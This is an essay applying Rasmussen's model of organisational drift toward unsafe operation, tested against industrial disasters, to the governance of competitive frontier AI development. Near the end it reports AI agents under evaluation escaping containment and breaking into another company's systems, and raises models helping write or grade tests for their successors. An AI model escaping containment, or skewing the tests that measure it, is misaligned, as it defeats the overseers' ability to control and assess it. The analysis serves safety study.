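# Rasmussen's model of drift toward unsafe operation, applied to competitive AI development

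## Rasmussen's model: levels, pressures and boundaries

Rasmussen's model of drift is a theory of how serious accidents happen in organisations that do hazardous work. It claims that everyday practice in these organisations gradually moves toward the limit of what is safe, because the pressure to save money and effort is constant while signs of danger are rare. The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen gave the theory its best-known form in 1997, with ferries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations in mind. The companies now competing to build the most capable AI systems also handle a hazardous technology under commercial pressure, so the model can help examine how that pressure affects their safeguards.

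Rasmussen worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where his group began by designing control and safety systems for process plants. Accident records soon led the group to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers and finally lawmakers. In *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy*, Le Coze follows the same path through about 30 papers, from models of individual thinking to models of whole industries.

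### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise put to sea with its bow doors open, flooded, and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, the British government's page on the case, gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation, published that September, had confirmed 188 deaths.

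Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew the causes of the accident as a tree that extends well beyond the open doors and whoever should have closed them. The ship had lost stability because the shipyard had added equipment that increased its weight, haulage companies' routines put excess loads aboard, and the people who managed passengers had allowed excess numbers. Other causes affected how the crew left port. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure had changed. The same managers put the crews under time pressure, and the crews had developed working habits that Rasmussen labelled "unsafe heuristics".

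In Rasmussen's reading, all these people were trying to be cost-effective in their own jobs, and some did not work for the ferry company. None could see how all their decisions fitted together. Someone loading lorries had no way of knowing how far the passenger office had already reduced the ship's stability. Once their decisions had created these conditions, a single ordinary act or omission was enough to trigger the accident.

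### Six levels of control

Rasmussen treated safety as a control problem in the engineering sense, in which someone compares the actual state of a process with a target and acts on the difference. In an industrial society, the people who do this work at several levels of a hierarchy, and only those near the bottom handle the dangerous process directly.

| Level | What it passes down | What it receives from below |
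|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| The hazardous work itself | | |

The instructions passed down from each level are always too general to carry out as written. A law ranks safety against other goals, such as employment and the balance of trade. Regulators and industry associations turn the law into rules for certain kinds of workplace, and a company interprets those rules for its own equipment. At each step, people fill in details from local knowledge, so every level involves judgement, and these judgements can diverge.

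Each level also faces outside pressure. Governments face shifts in the political climate and public awareness. Companies face changing markets, financial pressure, and changes in the education and competence of their staff. At the bottom level, technology changes fast. In response, management structures change more slowly than technology, and law changes more slowly still. Rasmussen estimated that regulators typically need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. American law could avoid this delay through its "general duty clause", which requires every employer to provide a workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and leaves the employer to work out how.

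That kind of rule suited Rasmussen's idea of control. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) explains the idea by comparing two weapons. A gunner with a conventional cannon calculates the shell's path in advance, and if the target moves unexpectedly after firing, the shell misses. A homing missile tracks its target and corrects its course in flight, so the person launching it only has to specify the target and know the missile's limits. Detailed safety rules are like the cannon. They can work in a stable industry, where the people writing them know what conditions to expect. In a changing industry, Rasmussen wanted control by feedback, which depends on the information that travels upward. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote. He would therefore ask whether each decision-maker at each level knows the objective,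 receives information about the actual state of affairs in comparable terms, and understands the hazard well enough to respond. He would then ask about commitment, such as whether managers will pay to maintain the defences.

Rasmussen used tanker and ferry accidents to map conflicts between the levels in shipping. By his account, competition in the depressed market of the 1980s neutralised the insurers and national administrations that might otherwise have upheld standards. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and certify them, and owners and societies did not keep legislators properly informed. Shipyards relied on established practice while the technology was changing quickly. Control from the upper levels had weakened, and so had the reports from below that might have led to stronger control.

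Rasmussen thought researchers had mostly missed such interactions because each discipline studied its own level. Lawyers and political scientists studied the top, engineers studied the bottom, and management scholars studied managers in general, with little regard to what a company made or how it could kill people. He recalled that after a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official warned on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were taking over the running of ships from shipping professionals.

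### Why "human error" explains little

Accident reviews often cite human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen did not dispute the figure but thought it followed from the nature of written instructions. Whoever writes an instruction usually considers one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way at once and meets conditions the writer could not foresee. In practice, then, nobody follows rules to the letter, and civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. Field studies had found that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and that their violations are quite rational given the workload and timing. After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, even if that person was working the way everyone else did.

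The search for a "root cause" has a similar weakness. An analyst can trace any chain of events back indefinitely, and where they stop depends on whether they want to understand behaviour, punish someone or improve the system.

Rasmussen also argued that if an extra safety measure had prevented the slip that triggered an accident, another slip would very likely have triggered it at another time. A single accident cannot confirm this, because nobody can replay events without the original slip. The claim is convincing only where the organisation was already so close to the boundary of safe operation that almost any slip would have caused an accident, which investigators have to establish case by case. In support, Rasmussen cited court reports on four disasters: the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion in England, the gas release at Bhopal in India, and Chernobyl.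 In all four he saw a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under the pressure of a competitive environment. Chernobyl is an odd example of competitive pressure, because a Soviet state power station had no commercial rivals, but pressure to deliver can evidently come from superiors as well as from markets.

Rasmussen still considered methods for predicting human reliability very important where a technical system tightly constrains a task and training can keep performance steady, as in the maintenance of a process plant's safety equipment. He objected to applying them to work in which people have room to choose.

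### The work space, its boundaries and its gradients

Rasmussen drew a diagram for that kind of work. It shows all the ways people could do a job as a space, and the way they currently do it as a point in that space. Three boundaries surround the point. Ways of working beyond the boundary of economic failure are too expensive for the organisation to survive. Those beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload require more effort than people can or will give. The third boundary, which Rasmussen called the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance", is the limit of safe operation, and ways of working beyond it can cause an irreversible accident.

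Within these limits, work practices vary constantly as local conditions change and people try different methods. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles in a gas or liquid. Random movement alone would carry practice in no particular direction, but two gradients give it one. Management creates a cost gradient, a steady pressure toward cheaper and faster work. Workers find an effort gradient as they vary their methods, because they discover which ones are less laborious and tend to keep those. The cost gradient leads away from economic failure and the effort gradient leads away from overload, so together they lead toward the one boundary that has no such gradient leading away from it. Rasmussen wrote that the result will very likely be a systematic migration toward the boundary of safe operation. This migration is made up of many decisions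 that each make sense locally, and later writers usually call it drift.

An important difference between the boundaries in the diagram is how people learn where they are. A firm that spends too much sees it in the accounts, and a crew with too much to do feels it by the end of the shift, but there may be no sign of the safety boundary until someone has crossed it. In many kinds of work this does little harm, because small mistakes are reversible and people learn from them. A driver who skids slightly and recovers, for example, has learned something about the road. Rasmussen regarded such less successful acts as a natural part of the search for good performance. Learning by crossing the boundary becomes a problem when the first crossing is irreversible.

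People therefore rely on a perceived boundary, which is where they believe the limit lies or where a rule or policy has put it. In the diagram, this boundary lies inside the real one, and Rasmussen labelled the gap between them the "error margin". An organisation that stays within its perceived boundary can still be in danger if it has drawn that boundary in the wrong place. Whether an accident can happen depends on the safety margin, the distance between actual practice and the real boundary. The last element of the diagram, the counter-gradient, is an arrow pointing away from the boundary. Rasmussen's example was a campaign for "safety culture", but the term covers any pressure that pushes practice back from the boundary, including a regulation or an inspector's power to stop work.

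Competition intensifies these pressures. Rasmussen argues that commercial success implies operating at the fringes of accepted practice, because a firm can gain something there that its more cautious rivals forgo. In a critical period, the firm explores those fringes further and risks crossing the limits of accepted practice.

The analogy with physics also shows the model's limits. A physicist who describes a gas by its boundary conditions and gradients does not follow individual molecules. Similarly, the diagram shows the direction in which practice moves, but not who will trigger an accident or when. It has no units and cannot be used to calculate how fast practice drifts or how much counter-pressure would hold it. Later studies examined how well the idea stands up to measurement. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts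 Institute of Technology nevertheless drew a hopeful conclusion from it. She points out that adaptation of this kind is a search for better performance and so is far from random, which should make it predictable and perhaps controllable.

### Why layers of defence decay

Designers of dangerous plants install several safeguards in series, so that one can fail without causing an accident. This strategy, known as defence in depth, means that safety does not rely on people keeping clear of the boundary. Rasmussen saw that this redundancy also creates a weakness. When somebody disables or neglects one safeguard, the others still hold, so the loss of protection stays hidden while the saving in time or money is immediate.

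Whether a shortcut is safe depends on which other safeguards have lapsed, often in departments or companies that the person taking it never sees. A stranger's actions can therefore move the boundary of safe operation closer to that person. Rasmussen concluded that where the pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates, such defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time", and investigators often find afterwards that the conditions for the accident were in place before something triggered it. He added that most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems seemed to have come from operation outside the conditions assumed in the original safety analysis. Calculations about layered safeguards are reliable only if those conditions hold.

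Bhopal is the clearest of Rasmussen's examples. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant there, as Leveson recounts, cost cutting and political pressure led the company and its Indian subsidiary to eliminate refrigeration, put off maintenance, reduce the workforce and change how workers replaced one another between shifts. No single decision took the plant to the boundary of safe operation. In December 1984 a maintenance worker washing out pipes left out a slip disk, a plate that seals off a section of pipe, and the worst industrial accident in history followed. Leveson agrees with Rasmussen that something else would have triggered the accident if the disk had been in place. She mentions a similar leak the year before that did not have catastrophic consequences. Comparing the two leaks is about as close as one can get to rerunning the accident, and the comparison fits a plant where leaks were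 no longer exceptional and protection was running out, though the difference in outcomes could also be partly due to chance.

### Three remedies

Correcting individual deviations will not stop drift if drift is the normal condition of hazardous work, so Rasmussen looked at ways to change how people behave near the boundary.

One approach is to widen the margin between normal operation and the point at which people lose control. Rasmussen expected little from this, because people adapt to the new limit and use up the added margin. As examples of behaviour compensating for a safety measure, he cited research on anti-lock car brakes, including a German comparison of taxis with and without them, and a Danish report on new bicycle paths in Copenhagen. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had named this tendency risk homeostasis, meaning that people act to keep the risk they perceive stable. Rasmussen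 thought instead that drivers respond to how the car handles near the limit of control, with no abstract quantity of risk in mind.

On Rasmussen's account, people who have moved up to the new limit may also be less safe than before the improvement if the redesigned system leaves less room for recovery once control begins to slip, or passes more abruptly from control to loss of control. A few traffic studies are weak evidence for a general law about organisations, though, and Rasmussen himself claimed no more than "very likely". Even on his account, a wider margin helps until people adapt to it, and he did not estimate how long that takes.

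Instruction and safety campaigns leave the system as it is and create a counter-gradient to the pressure of cost. Rasmussen accepted that they can maintain the safety margin, and he credited such approaches with much of the high level of safety that industry had already reached. But he wrote that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because a campaign works only while it is kept up, whereas the pressure of cost is always present in the work. He thought significant further gains would require attention to whatever shapes behaviour in a particular workplace.

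Rasmussen called making the boundary visible the most promising approach. Analysts identify explicitly where safe operation ends, and workers get that information in a form they can use and a chance to learn how to cope near the limit. He also saw an economic advantage in working close to a known boundary. This may be safer than officially keeping a large margin from an unknown one, because large margins are likely to erode unpredictably under pressure. A competitive firm would also find this remedy the easiest to accept, since it does not require the firm to give up performance permanently.

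Making the boundary visible depends, however, on someone being able to find it. For nuclear and chemical plants, engineers had developed predictive risk analysis to specify the conditions under which a design is acceptably safe, and managers can monitor those conditions once the plant is running. For less structured work, Rasmussen admitted that locating the boundary was "still a research issue", and he sorted hazards into classes partly for that reason. The 1997 paper did not report a trial of the remedy in a working organisation, so he put it at the top of his list on the basis of reasoning. Decision-makers who can see the boundary may still have strong reasons to approach it. By 2000 Rasmussen seems to have wanted to combine the remedy with other measures. His work with Svedung describes a strategy of identifying the boundary and making it visible, along with efforts to counteract the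 pressures that drive decision-makers toward it.

### Mapping an accident across the levels

Rasmussen and his Swedish colleague Inge Svedung also developed the AcciMap, a diagram for applying the model to particular cases. It places the decisions behind an accident on the levels of control and links them by cause. In their worked example, a truck went into a ditch on a slippery, snowy road, a roadside boulder ruptured its tank, and oil ran into a stream connected to a town's drinking water. The bottom row of the AcciMap shows the physical scene, and the row above it shows the sequence of events. Higher rows show the decisions that shaped those events: the haulage company's transport schedule, the planning of road maintenance and its budget, the design rules for tanks, and national transport policy. Most of these were normal decisions by people doing their jobs, and the map includes them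 whether or not anyone broke a rule. Rasmussen and Svedung meant it for improving systems, not assigning blame, so the analyst selects items where a different decision could have changed the outcome rather than aiming for a complete and truthful record of the facts. From several such maps, the analyst can build a generic one for a whole activity, such as the transport of dangerous goods, to identify the organisations that deserve closer study. An AcciMap can show where someone could have intervened, but it cannot prove that an organisation drifted, because the person drawing it has already decided which connections matter.

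Leveson started from the upper levels of this scheme in building her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She extended control downward into the technical system and the process of developing it, which Rasmussen and Svedung had treated as an input. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints at any level, and can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still defends this view of safety as a control problem for industries that now run largely on software.

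## Tests and criticisms of the model in other industries

In 1997 Rasmussen offered a diagram and a handful of disasters that seemed to fit it. Kim Vicente, a Canadian engineer who had worked with Rasmussen at Risø, turned the argument into statements that an investigator could compare with the record of an accident. Vicente and colleagues drew seven predictions from the model:

1. Safety arises from the whole system, so politicians, managers and planners affect it as much as front-line workers do.
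2. Accidents have several causes, and these lie at several levels.
3. The levels fail to inform one another, so their decisions do not fit together.
4. Missing feedback is part of the reason, because people at one level cannot see how their decisions combine with those made elsewhere.
5. Working practice drifts under the cost gradient and the effort gradient.
6. It drifts at more than one level.
7. Defences erode gradually, until an ordinary event releases the accident.

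Some of these predictions are hard to disprove, because almost any large accident has several causes, and an investigator who looks for one at every level will usually find it. The predictions about drift are easier to disprove, since they require a change in a particular direction over time before the accident.

### Contaminated water and infected beef

In May 2000, E. coli got into the water supply of Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and 2,300 fell ill. In a 2006 paper, Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen compared the causes documented in the public inquiry's 700-page report with the model's predictions and found close agreement. The causes ranged from physical conditions and the unsafe practices of individual workers, through weak oversight by local government and a provincial agency, to budget cuts by the provincial government. Some of these forces had been at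 work for 20 years, and the people involved had received very little feedback on how these forces affected safety.

The inquiry found that Walkerton's water operators had for years added too little chlorine and written false readings in their log. The private laboratory that tested the water sent its alarming results only to the town's utility, and no rule required it to tell the health authorities. A municipal water utility has no competitors, so the case also suggests that the cost gradient can come from a public budget as well as from a market. The test is limited, though, because it covers one case, which researchers sympathetic to the model chose after the deaths, and it relies on an inquiry that had already decided which facts mattered.

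Andrea Cassano-Piché, Vicente and Greg Jamieson repeated the exercise for British beef in 2009, mapping the factors behind the spread of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), which causes a fatal brain disease in humans. *‘When Food Kills’*, by Nayak and Waterson, recounts how BSE entered the human and animal food supply between 1986 and 1996 despite regulators' efforts. By 2006 it had killed 150 people in Britain. Lost exports and weaker demand at home cost £1.15 billion within twelve months of the link to the human disease. The case exposed failures at the agriculture ministry and a conflict between promoting beef and protecting consumers. Rasmussen described this kind of pressure on the upper levels.

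The BSE case complicates the model's prediction about missing feedback. At Walkerton, someone had the information and did not pass it on, whereas much of the information about BSE did not yet exist. In the late 1980s, according to the European Environment Agency, no test could reliably detect the pathogen, and policy-makers could not tell which cattle tissues were free of it or whether any level of exposure was harmless. Better reporting between the levels would not have revealed the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen's preferred remedy, making the boundary visible, would have required further scientific research first.

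Other researchers have since drawn AcciMaps of accidents including a mid-air collision and a railway crash. Nayak and Waterson mapped two British outbreaks of E. coli, one in Scotland in 1996 with 496 cases and 18 deaths, and one in Wales in 2005 with 157 cases and one death. One built the maps from the official reports, the other reviewed them, and they discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. Some factors appeared in both outbreaks and others in only one. In the Scottish case, a butcher's business with 40 employees had no documented system for tracking the outlets it supplied, and a gap in regulation left it exempt from the meat products regulations of 1994.

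Maps like these are better evidence for the model's prediction that accidents have causes at several levels than for its predictions about drift, because their arrows do not show how much practice changed from year to year.

### Simulating the diagram

Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears tried another approach in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017), which turns the diagram into a computer simulation. They used system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that rise or fall over time, with equations for how each quantity affects the rate at which others change. These equations form feedback loops. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop amplifies it.

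Rasmussen's theory implies both balancing and reinforcing feedback loops. In the balancing loops, management responds to high costs by pressing for savings, which bring costs down again, and a near miss can frighten people into working more carefully. The dangerous loop is the reinforcing one, in which people work a little beyond their usual limit, nothing goes wrong, they come to accept the new limit, and they later go beyond that too. *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety by Rasmussen and the physician Richard Cook, added a "marginal boundary" to the diagram to mark where an organisation believes its danger zone begins. This corresponds to the perceived boundary, and the reinforcing loop can make it creep outward.

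In Morrison and Wears's simulation, pressure for better performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance itself drift. The organisation can then end up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. The simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described in a variety of scenarios, and Morrison and Wears ran further experiments to look for ways to make such a system safer.

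A simulation of this kind can show that a theory's assumptions lead to its conclusion. This is useful here because Rasmussen made his argument in words and a sketch, where a missing step is easy to overlook. But Morrison and Wears wrote their equations to represent Rasmussen's ideas, so it is not very surprising that the output resembles what he described. To test the simulation against real organisations, someone would have to estimate the strength of each loop from one organisation's records and then predict what happened in another.

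### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a similar theory by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 when hot gas escaped past the rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found eroded seals on 14 of the previous 24 missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). NASA classed the seals among the parts whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill its crew. This classification should have held up launches, but managers kept waiving the constraint because earlier flights had succeeded. In time they came to expect erosion and stopped treating it as an anomaly. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance: a departure from a safety norm comes to count as normal because nothing bad has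 followed. Rasmussen's gradients explain why practice moves, and Vaughan adds that the people watching are not alarmed because their perceived boundary moves too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her as finding that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, so her account differs from the idea that managers knowingly gamble with lives.

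Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, studied an accident that involved no commercial pressure. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In 2000 Snook attributed the accident to "practical drift", in which local units adapt central rules to their own circumstances until practice no longer matches the original design. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes this as "uncoupling", in contrast to Rasmussen's gradients. Each unit's adaptations work well while it operates more or less alone, but they become dangerous when units suddenly depend on one another and each assumes that the other still follows the written rules. Snook thus adds to Rasmussen's model an explanation of how drift can stay harmless for years and then become deadly within minutes. Snook's version of drift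 also requires less than Rasmussen's, since local convenience is enough to start it.

Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and pilot, built most directly on Rasmussen with his idea of drift into failure. Dekker emphasised that drift happens in small steps, each of which sets the standard by which people judge the next. One of his main examples is the Alaska Airlines jet that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the screw that moved its horizontal stabiliser wore out. Over about three decades, the interval between lubrications of that part had grown from 300–350 flight hours to about 2,550, through extensions that each looked modest compared with the one before. Dekker also argued that complex systems are so opaque that the people inside them often cannot see drift at all. If he is right, it is harder than it sounds to make the boundary visible, as Rasmussen hoped to do.

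### Thirty-three studies of normalised deviance

Vaughan's concept has spread to many industries, and Sedlar and colleagues reviewed the results. Their search of four databases in February 2021 found 147 papers, of which they kept 33 on safety in high-risk industries. They coded relevant passages and identified seven recurring components: desensitisation to risk, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings. All seven appeared in each main group of industries.

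Many of the examples seem to fit Rasmussen's gradients. Train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. Clinicians sometimes disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken from anaesthesia, to get the operating room ready for the next one. The review also found that a new protective measure can lead people to drop older precautions, much as Rasmussen expected. But the pattern varied by industry. Desensitisation to risk appeared in 8 of the 9 papers on process industries and only 3 of the 14 on healthcare, although production pressure appeared in 11 of the healthcare papers.

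Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the evidence, because most of the literature was conceptual and the usual tools did not apply. They list 13 of the 33 works as conceptual articles. Most of the others start from accidents, incident reports or malpractice claims, and only a few involved observing ordinary work or interviewing people about it. Barkett and colleagues overstate the review's findings when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. A count of papers that mention production pressure shows how researchers explain accidents, but not how often production pressure causes them.

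### Selection, hindsight and the unmeasured boundary

Researchers studied most of these cases because an accident had happened. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they are exhaustively documented, and accept that such cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. They defend the choice on practical grounds, since organisations that have not had a disaster seldom release the documents researchers need. This is a reasonable defence of using case studies to understand a mechanism, but it leaves the frequency of failure unknown.

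The case studies show how common drift was in plants that had accidents, but not in plants that didn't. Suppose that 10 out of 100 chemical plants have a serious accident, and investigators find that 9 of the 10 had drifted. If 81 of the other 90 had also drifted, drift would be equally common in both groups and would not help a regulator identify which plants to worry about. One of the papers in the review by Sedlar and colleagues reports that shortcuts rarely lead to serious process safety problems, so many plants may drift without having a serious accident.

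Supporters of the model can answer that it allows for plants that drift without an accident, since practice can stay close to the boundary for years and an accident still needs a trigger. That is a fair reading of Rasmussen. But if accidents support the model and their absence is compatible with it, the evidence has to come from measurements of the drift itself.

A related problem is that hindsight makes the erosion of the seals that destroyed Challenger look like a steady approach to disaster. At the time, it was one of many problems at NASA, where technical anomalies were routine and most did not destroy a spacecraft. The best reply is evidence recorded before the accident. Dillon and colleagues, whose work Sedlar and colleagues describe, mapped the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions over time. Early missions produced far more reports than the later ones that preceded the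 losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Dillon and colleagues thought it more likely that people had stopped reporting what they had come to regard as normal than that engineers had steadily fixed the faults. The history of Columbia supports their explanation. Insulation foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA downgraded the problem without having fixed it, only months before a piece of foam punctured the shuttle's wing.

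Some accidents fit a competing theory equally well. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody could foresee, so serious accidents are unavoidable even without drift. The usual example is Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Barkett and colleagues point instead to years of improvised workarounds that had become standard practice there. They regard the two explanations as complementary, and they may be right, but an accident that both theories can explain is not evidence for one over the other.

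The most damaging objection is that researchers have seldom measured the boundary, and they need to know where it is to show that practice moved toward it. The day before the Challenger launch, for example, the forecast was about −1 °C, and the engineers did not have enough data to say how the seals would perform below 12 °C. Researchers often measure how far practice has departed from written procedure instead, which is easier, but the procedure may be wrong. As Sedlar and colleagues point out, failing to take the right action in medicine and firefighting can be as deadly as taking the wrong one, so a departure from the rules may be an improvement.

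In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) finds that drift is hard to detect even at software companies, which record a great deal about their operations. Many of the useful signals, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a whole. When a team hires people to work on new features, the share of its time that goes to maintenance falls even if the hours do not. Standard methods for spotting anomalies can therefore confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk. Software also changes so often, and accidents are so rare, that a measuring scheme may be out of date before an accident can validate it. Krasnovsky proposes tracking drift using a geometry designed for shares that add up to one.

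### Observations that would count against the model

The claim that practice drifts would be hard to defend if researchers followed a group of organisations under steady cost pressure, with only weak pressure toward safety, and found that their practices changed in no particular direction or stayed a constant distance from danger. A comparison of similar plants could count against the claim that drift leads to accidents if the plants that had accidents had drifted no further than the rest. If inquiries regularly found that every safeguard was in good order until the moment of the accident, that would contradict the prediction of gradual erosion and favour Perrow's account.

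Researchers testing the model would have to specify in advance which practices to measure, which direction counts as dangerous, and which counter-gradients (pressures against drift) are present. Otherwise a supporter of the model could explain any organisation that failed to drift by citing a counter-gradient that nobody had noticed. Maintenance intervals, overdue inspections and waived launch constraints would be sensible measures, because an organisation can track them while it is still running safely.

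## The levels of control over frontier AI, from government to engineers

Rasmussen thought researchers had to study control separately for each kind of hazard, identifying the decision-makers, what each was trying to achieve and what each could see of the work. In AI, researchers first applied this approach to systems that public agencies and carmakers had already put into use. Only recently have they applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

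### How Rasmussen's ideas reached AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) brought drift into the study of AI by applying seven of Leveson's lessons to AI systems. One of them is that drift is predictable enough for designers to prevent it or for operators to detect it from early indicators. Dobbe therefore wants audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to continue for as long as an AI system is running, but he expects difficulties with all three. People may change their behaviour when they know an audit is coming, investigators tend to settle on a single root cause, and staff stay silent if nobody follows up their reports or if they fear punishment.

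Dobbe's cases include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American investigators named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers. These cases show that harm can come from an organisation as much as from its software. They don't show practice changing over time, so Dobbe drew the lesson about drift from other industries and did not demonstrate it in AI.

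Some later work still concerns public services. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) mapped the controls around a tool that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide welfare claims. The study's eight participants, from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups, identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. The exercise needed officials willing to explain how the tool worked, and a company with rivals has more reason to refuse to explain its own systems.

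*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) comes closer to frontier AI, using Leveson's method to trace how people could lose control of AI systems, including through failures of governance and organisation. But it sets aside whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems, which is where competition matters most. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the preconditions of older disasters throughout the information technology sector: permanent rush, weak internal controls and cultures that discourage bad news. They argue that AI is not too novel for safety science to assess. They also reject discussion of catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, but their organisational argument does not depend on this rejection.

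*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that established risk management had still been applied comparatively little to frontier AI. Barkett and colleagues did apply Vaughan's normalization of deviance to frontier developers, but they concede that they partly conflate competition between companies with competition between states, which Rasmussen's levels separate.

### Who works at each level

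| Level | In frontier AI | Example of what it passes down | Example of what it receives from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislatures, presidents, governors | California's frontier AI law | OpenAI's request to strengthen that law |
| Regulators and associations | State agencies, AI testing institutes, standards bodies, industry groups | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies' incident reports |
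| Company | Boards and investors | The company's safety framework | Quarterly evidence of progress |
| Management | Executives | Release dates and time for testing | Results of safety tests |
| Staff | Research, safety and security staff | Limits on what a model can reach during a test | Observations of how the model behaves |
| The hazardous work | Training, testing and running models | | |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed, and all three states now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).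 A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require.

Companies also make requests of government. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). In Europe, the code of practice fills in the detail of the AI Act. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) described the code, then still in draft, as a central reference point for developers, users and regulators.

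Inside a company, executives and staff turn the instructions into schedules and tests. Executives set the deadline for testing, and staff decide how to confine a model during the tests. The results that staff report back up can be alarming. Barkett and colleagues recount, from OpenAI's own report, that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's live systems.

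Some information goes from engineers to government without passing through the levels in between. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

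### What differs from a ferry company

Frontier developers write most of their own safety rules. Barkett and colleagues point out that the same companies define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain their releases. They compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

Letting companies write their own safety rules can be reasonable. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson prefers company management to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable. Rasmussen also welcomed general duties that left companies to work out the details, but he noted that governments usually required companies to document how they met those duties and to disclose the documents to the agency, local officials and the people at risk. SB 53 resembles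 that arrangement, and its success depends on whether anyone outside the company can judge the documents.

That is harder in AI than in shipping. Shipping had classification societies, insurers and naval architects separate from the shipowners, though competition weakened some of them. In AI, as Barkett and colleagues argue, people gain the expertise to evaluate a frontier system largely by building one, so each year developers know more than any outside body can assess. People who leave developers can take some of that knowledge to outside bodies, but people can also move from outside bodies to developers. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

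An AI model can do harm before its release, during training, testing or internal use by employees, whereas a ferry endangers its passengers only once it carries them. The July 2026 incident happened during an evaluation. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model therefore misses part of the hazardous work. It also gives the company an incentive to keep a risky model for internal use, where fewer outsiders will see what it does.

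The last difference affects the structure of Rasmussen's diagram. He placed staff above the hazardous process because they observe it and act on it. At the leading developers, AI systems now write much of the code and do some of the research, so part of the process has moved up to the staff level. If a model helps write or grade the tests for its successor, its faults can distort the results that executives rely on. Rasmussen's warning that control is only as good as its measuring channel applies especially here, because AI systems are now part of the channel used to measure the hazard they pose. Singer and colleagues list the full automation of AI research among the challenges California has yet to address.

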